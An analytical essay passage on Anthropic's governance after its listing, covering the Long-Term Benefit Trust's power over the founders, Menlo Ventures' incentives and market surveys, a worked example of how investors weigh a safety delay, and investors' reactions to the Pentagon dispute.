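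The newer criticism is that the trust cannot restrain the founders. Tallarita described a dispute over holding back an advanced model for a couple of months, in which founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Employees have a lot of money in Anthropic shares, so a costly delay would hurt them too. At the listing, Amodei responded to such concerns by promising to take as long as necessary to make models safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." His promise does not address Tallarita's point about what the founders could do if they changed their minds. The unanimity rule is a better answer, because a single dissenting founder could keep the trust in place.

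Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic through the Class F share until enough of them leave, and the trust to take over after that. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its current membership supports that view, as the four trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics, although Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was among the first trustees. Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in several fields, including AI safety, and the vacant seat could go to someone with safety expertise. Still, trustees without it might have to rely on Anthropic's own staff to tell them how dangerous a model is.

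Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objected in The Verge that trustees have no authority over day-to-day decisions. Tangermann's *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (2026) quotes him, along with a former Anthropic employee who doubts that the trust has any meaningful power. Anthropic agrees about the day-to-day decisions. It said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary business, and that the trust was there for extreme events and long-range risks. But a dangerous release may look like ordinary business until something goes wrong.

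Trustees do seem to have a say before that point. They reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos, one of its most capable models. If so, they influenced a commercially important decision, although there is no sign that management wanted a wide release and gave way. The trust is not known to have removed a director. OpenAI formally goes further by giving its Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a release.

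Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Verge that the trust and the founders hold the governance power, so the public can only decide whether to trust them to balance society's interests. She sees Anthropic's need for money as the real constraint on them. The company kept about $117 billion from the offering and private sale, but Zinner counts roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic therefore still depends on investors, though more on public markets and large suppliers than on Menlo, which has put in $1 billion.

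OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Sam Altman and used it in November 2023, but they could not make the decision last. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days after the firing. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Anthropic's trustees could replace directors who gave in to that kind of pressure, while OpenAI had no separate body that could. But the trustees could not make employees stay or investors keep buying the shares.

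## Where Menlo's interests and Anthropic's safety mission agree and conflict

Menlo's wishes still matter even though it does not control Anthropic, because Anthropic still needs investors and its own staff own a lot of its stock. Menlo's partners praise Anthropic's concern for safety, but mostly because it attracts customers and protects the business. No Menlo partner is known to have said publicly that the firm would accept a costly delay for safety. Menlo's interests match the safety mission when a danger would hurt Anthropic's share price while Menlo still owns the stock, and conflict with it when other people would bear most of the harm.

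### What Menlo's partners say about safety

In its anniversary post, Menlo Ventures recalls that when it first invested in 2023, the founders combined technical depth with "clarity of purpose" and it saw room for another independent developer of foundation models. The post does not mention safety. When the Anthology Fund launched in 2024, Murphy spoke of combining Menlo's experience in building companies with Anthropic's technology.

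In its March 2025 investment post, Menlo Ventures presented safety as a quality of the product, writing that Anthropic designs Claude for "reliability, steerability, and alignment" so that businesses can trust it. But Menlo also wrote that customers keep choosing Anthropic because of its technical leadership. Deedy Das discussed Anthropic on the Latent Space podcast later that year, and the notes to the episode, *Anthropic, Glean & OpenRouter*, describe Anthropic as the fastest-growing software company in history.

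Murphy made his most extensive comments about safety on TechCrunch's podcast in July 2026. According to Recall's automated summary, he called trust and safety a core part of the investment thesis and said it had set Anthropic apart with business customers. But safety is not among the three pillars of the thesis listed elsewhere in the summary: the team, its technical advantage and its large strategic partners. He also described Anthropic's leaders as mission-driven and said they invest in life sciences to do good, not only for immediate revenue.

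He came closest to accepting a delay when he defended Anthropic's caution in releasing powerful models. He argued that a catastrophe or security breach could damage the industry's reputation and slow later innovation. This argument justifies giving up some revenue now, but only to protect later revenue. It leaves open what Menlo would want if caution let a competitor take a permanent lead.

A few days later Murphy gave the 20VC interview. 20VC's timestamps for the video include "When to Take Money Off the Table" and "Menlo's Anthropic Carry", but none are about safety. The host may have chosen the topics, so the timestamps are weak evidence of Murphy's own priorities.

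After the listing, Murphy told CNBC that the firm's job is "to get dollars back into foundations and endowments", as Dina reported in The Next Web. Any venture firm has this duty to its limited partners. But Anthropic's directors, unlike Menlo's partners, must weigh the public benefit against shareholders' interests.

Other investors talk in much the same way. Salesforce Ventures' *Behind the Investment* (2026) has a section called "A Bet on Constitutional AI", after Anthropic's method of training models to follow written principles. But it says the firm's interest began with a search for the best team to bring AI models to businesses.

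### Menlo's surveys of the AI market

Menlo also shapes how customers and investors see Anthropic by publishing widely read figures on which AI models businesses use. In June and July 2025, it surveyed 150 technical decision-makers for its mid-year report, at companies with at least 5,000 employees and startups that had raised at least $5 million (Menlo Ventures, 2025). Respondents estimated how much of their AI work ran on each model, and Menlo gave larger users more weight.

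A bigger survey of 495 decision-makers at US enterprises followed in November. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) again weighted the answers by scale, but then compared them with published financial figures to estimate spending. They put Anthropic's share of spending at 40%, up from 12% in 2023, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. The July report had measured usage instead of spending, so comparing its 32% for Anthropic with the later 40% doesn't reliably measure growth.

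Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI, got a very different result two months later. Its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) found OpenAI well ahead.

| | Menlo, July 2025 | Menlo, December 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 150, at large companies and startups | 495, at US enterprises | 100, at very large companies worldwide |
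| Measure | Usage | Estimated spending | Spending |
| Leader | Anthropic, 32% | Anthropic, 40% | OpenAI, about 56% |
| OpenAI's share | 25% | 27% | About 56% |
| The publisher's own investment | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Each investor found its own portfolio company in first place, but differences between their samples explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues left out startups, including the coding startups that buy large amounts of model output, and acknowledged that market shares among startups may look very different. Menlo considered the size of startups' applications when weighting its results, which probably helped Anthropic, the leader in coding in both firms' figures. Menlo did not disclose the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much a few heavy users affected the result.

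Wang and colleagues also cite the data firm Yipit's panel of about 1,000 companies, in which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. Menlo's figures could still be right, because a company that uses both may spend far more on one. The surveys all show that Anthropic was gaining quickly, and its later revenue growth supports that. It is less certain whether Anthropic had already overtaken OpenAI by late 2025.

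In both reports, Menlo discloses its stake by putting an asterisk after Anthropic's name and explaining it near the end, without giving the stake's size. Wang and colleagues disclosed their own interest much more prominently, writing "we are investors in OpenAI" in their opening paragraphs. They did not criticise Menlo by name, and Menlo is not known to have replied to their figures.

Menlo's December report came out two months before Anthropic raised money at a $380 billion valuation. There is no evidence that the report affected the valuation, but a report that businesses prefer Claude helps both Anthropic's sales and the value of Menlo's stake. The report also predicted growing demand for AI whose decisions people can explain, and named Goodfire as a company that would benefit.

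### Where the interests agree

Safety work also benefits investors if businesses pay more for models they can rely on. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, reports that an investor who dined with Dario Amodei during the Series D fundraising believed language models would never succeed unless they were trustworthy. Mathews does not name the investor or their firm.

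Menlo's own surveys give this argument mixed support. In Menlo's 2024 report, quoted in Willison (2024), 46% of organizations that moved to a new model gave security and safety as a reason, slightly more than named price (44%) or performance (42%). But these buyers were probably thinking of leaked data and wrong answers, not a model that evades human control. Preventing leaks and wrong answers helps sell Claude, but research on keeping models under human control may not bring in any customers.

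By mid-2025 Menlo had concluded that "performance drives decisions". Customers moved to new models within weeks, and a month after Claude 4 came out, 45% of Anthropic's users were on Claude 4 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute Anthropic's gains to its most advanced models. A lab that delayed its best model for safety tests would therefore be withholding the product its customers most want to buy.

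A short delay might still lose Anthropic only a modest amount of business. Only 11% of the builders in Menlo's mid-2025 survey had switched suppliers in the past year, and 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Large companies can leave more easily, however. Wang and colleagues found that 81% used or were testing three or more model families, so they could move work away from Claude without signing up a new supplier.

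Menlo also has reason to fear accidents, because it would lose a stake worth more than $20 billion on paper if a disaster destroyed Anthropic. Murphy's defence of cautious releases shows that he sees the danger. This gives Menlo a strong incentive to prevent accidents that the public would quickly trace to Claude, but a weaker one to prevent harm that builds up slowly or that nobody can trace to one company. Anthropic's caution has not yet cost its investors much. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model, a rollout some security professionals dismissed as marketing, and Murphy pointed out that the company was doing well financially.

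### Where the interests part

A shareholder can lose its whole investment but does not have to pay for the damage the company does to others. Suppose that releasing the model at once would keep Anthropic's share price where it is, but carry a 5% chance of an accident that makes the shares worthless and does $1 trillion of damage to other people. The three-month delay would remove that risk but cut the share price by 10%.

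Menlo's $22.5 billion stake would be worth $20.25 billion after the delay. With an immediate release, the stake would have a 95% chance of keeping its full value and a 5% chance of becoming worthless, for an average of about $21.4 billion. On average, the immediate release would therefore leave Menlo about $1.1 billion better off and everyone else $50 billion worse off. An investor that cared only about its average return would prefer the immediate release whenever the chance of disaster was below 10%, however much damage the disaster did to others.

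Real investors are more cautious than that. Menlo's partners have most of their paper wealth in one company, and few people would accept a 9% chance of losing a fortune to avoid a 10% fall. Many limited partners are pension funds and endowments with money throughout the economy, so a trillion-dollar disaster would hurt their other investments too. But they do not decide how Menlo behaves towards Anthropic, and even they would bear only a small part of the damage.

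Carried interest, the partners' share of a fund's profits, may once have made the conflict worse. In 2023 the Anthropic shares were worth about what Menlo had paid for them, so its partners stood to share in any gain, while the limited partners would have borne most of any loss. The shares are now worth at least twenty times what they cost, so the partners also have billions of dollars to lose.

Menlo's interests and Anthropic's safety mission also differ on timing. Venture funds usually have about ten years to invest and return money to their investors, and after the listing Menlo can start selling as the lock-ups end. A three-month delay matters much more to an investor that plans to sell next month than to one that plans to hold for another five years.

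Short holding periods do more harm when buyers don't know about a company's risks, because a reckless company's shares then sell for too much. Outside investors know much less about an unreleased model than Anthropic does, so a fund could sell its shares in 2027 and keep its profit even if a hidden flaw caused a disaster in 2030. Publishing safety findings promptly would bring investors' interests closer to the public's, because bad findings would lower the share price while the investors who had profited from the risk still owned the stock.

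### How investors can influence Anthropic without votes

An investor can pressure a company by hesitating to join its next funding round. Menlo had the most leverage of this kind at the end of 2023, when the $750 million Series D was larger than the previous round. By March 2026 Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Menlo's roughly $1 billion was less than 2% of that, and Anthropic could easily have replaced it.

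A company may also listen to an investor because the investor makes useful introductions. Menlo employs one partner to help its companies recruit and another to find them customers and business partners. A young startup may depend on such help, but Anthropic now has tens of billions of dollars in revenue and can reach almost any executive. It is not publicly known how much Menlo's introductions helped Anthropic in 2023 and 2024.

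Menlo could withhold its praise, but that would hurt Menlo too, and it probably needs Anthropic's goodwill more than Anthropic needs Menlo's. Menlo tells founders that closeness to leading companies is "an advantage that capital alone can’t buy", and Anthropic is the one it is best known for. A public quarrel would threaten the value of Menlo's stake, its reputation with founders and its part in the Anthology Fund.

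The share price is a stronger influence, even if no investor says anything. Anthropic's 5,300 employees own roughly ten times as much of the company as Menlo does, so a 10% fall would cost them about $23 billion. Tallarita told NPR that if safety decisions hurt the stock price, investors "will have reasons to exert some pressure on the company". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the new wealth to raise "egos and sense of stakes" inside Anthropic. Employees who want to protect the share price could argue for what investors want in meetings that Menlo no longer attends.

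### Whether investor money suits a safety-focused lab

Anthropic argues that commercial success lets it do more for safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who told Fortune that the company wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that building AI too fast is reckless, but that refusing to build it denies people its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian governments. On this view, investors like Menlo fund a careful company so that it can stay among the leaders, where rivals and governments have to pay attention to it.

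Critics doubt that Anthropic will stay careful. Legal experts told NPR that commercial demands could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*, reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Without a fixed measure, outsiders would struggle to show that it had put profit first. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

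Some critics object to the whole strategy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and joined a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. He thinks the company is reckless to keep developing advanced AI at all. Having more patient investors would not resolve his objection, because their money would still pay for more powerful models.

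Murphy has said that Anthropic raised so much capital that weaker competitors couldn't catch up. The remaining labs still compete fiercely, though having fewer competitors might in theory make the race less intense. Sam Altman recently described their rivalry as a "race dynamic in the fog of war". Investor money helped Anthropic become one of the leaders in that race, and the faster each lab moves, the more the others stand to lose by slowing down.

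### The Pentagon dispute and Amodei's pledge

Investors' wishes conflicted with one of Anthropic's safety positions in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and talks on a long-term contract failed at the end of February. President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which he said would force every government contractor to stop using Anthropic's technology.

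The Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Investors were more worried about sales to the contractors, since businesses accounted for about 80% of revenue and Anthropic was expected to go public soon. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that investors had restated their support for Anthropic but urged it to find a solution. Some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Others tried to ease the dispute through their contacts in the Trump administration.

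Anthropic's investors said little in public about its dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth. But one investor said that Anthropic had asked for silence, and another feared that speaking up would inflame the dispute. The investors' silence is therefore poor evidence that they opposed Anthropic's position.

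The six investors Mathews interviewed were divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he disagreed with Anthropic's stance, and J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but warned that America's adversaries face fewer constraints. Claude had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company. He said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't help.

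None of these reports mentions Menlo. Reuters reported that Lightspeed and Iconiq, another investment firm, had contacted Anthropic's executives and were discussing possible solutions with other investors, who may or may not have included Menlo. Menlo says it put more money into Anthropic afterwards, in the May 2026 round. The dispute evidently did not deter Menlo, but it is unclear whether the firm agreed with Amodei or simply expected the shares to rise.

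Anthropic had not given up its two restrictions when these reports appeared in early March. Some investors told Reuters that Amodei could not be seen to give in, because he would alienate a core group of employees and the customers who had come to Claude because of his stand. Employees can therefore oppose pressure from investors as well as add to it. Holding firm was easier here than it would be during a long delay to a major model, because the stand won Anthropic some customers even as it lost others.

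When Amodei pledged at the listing not to bend to business or political pressure, he added that the money raised had strengthened the company's resolve. The Pentagon dispute supports his pledge on political pressure, but the pledge on business pressure has not had a comparable test yet, because Anthropic is not known to have held back a model at a large and lasting cost to its shareholders. His promise to take as long as necessary also lets Anthropic decide how confident it must be that a model is safe, so commercial pressure could lower that standard without anyone openly breaking the promise.
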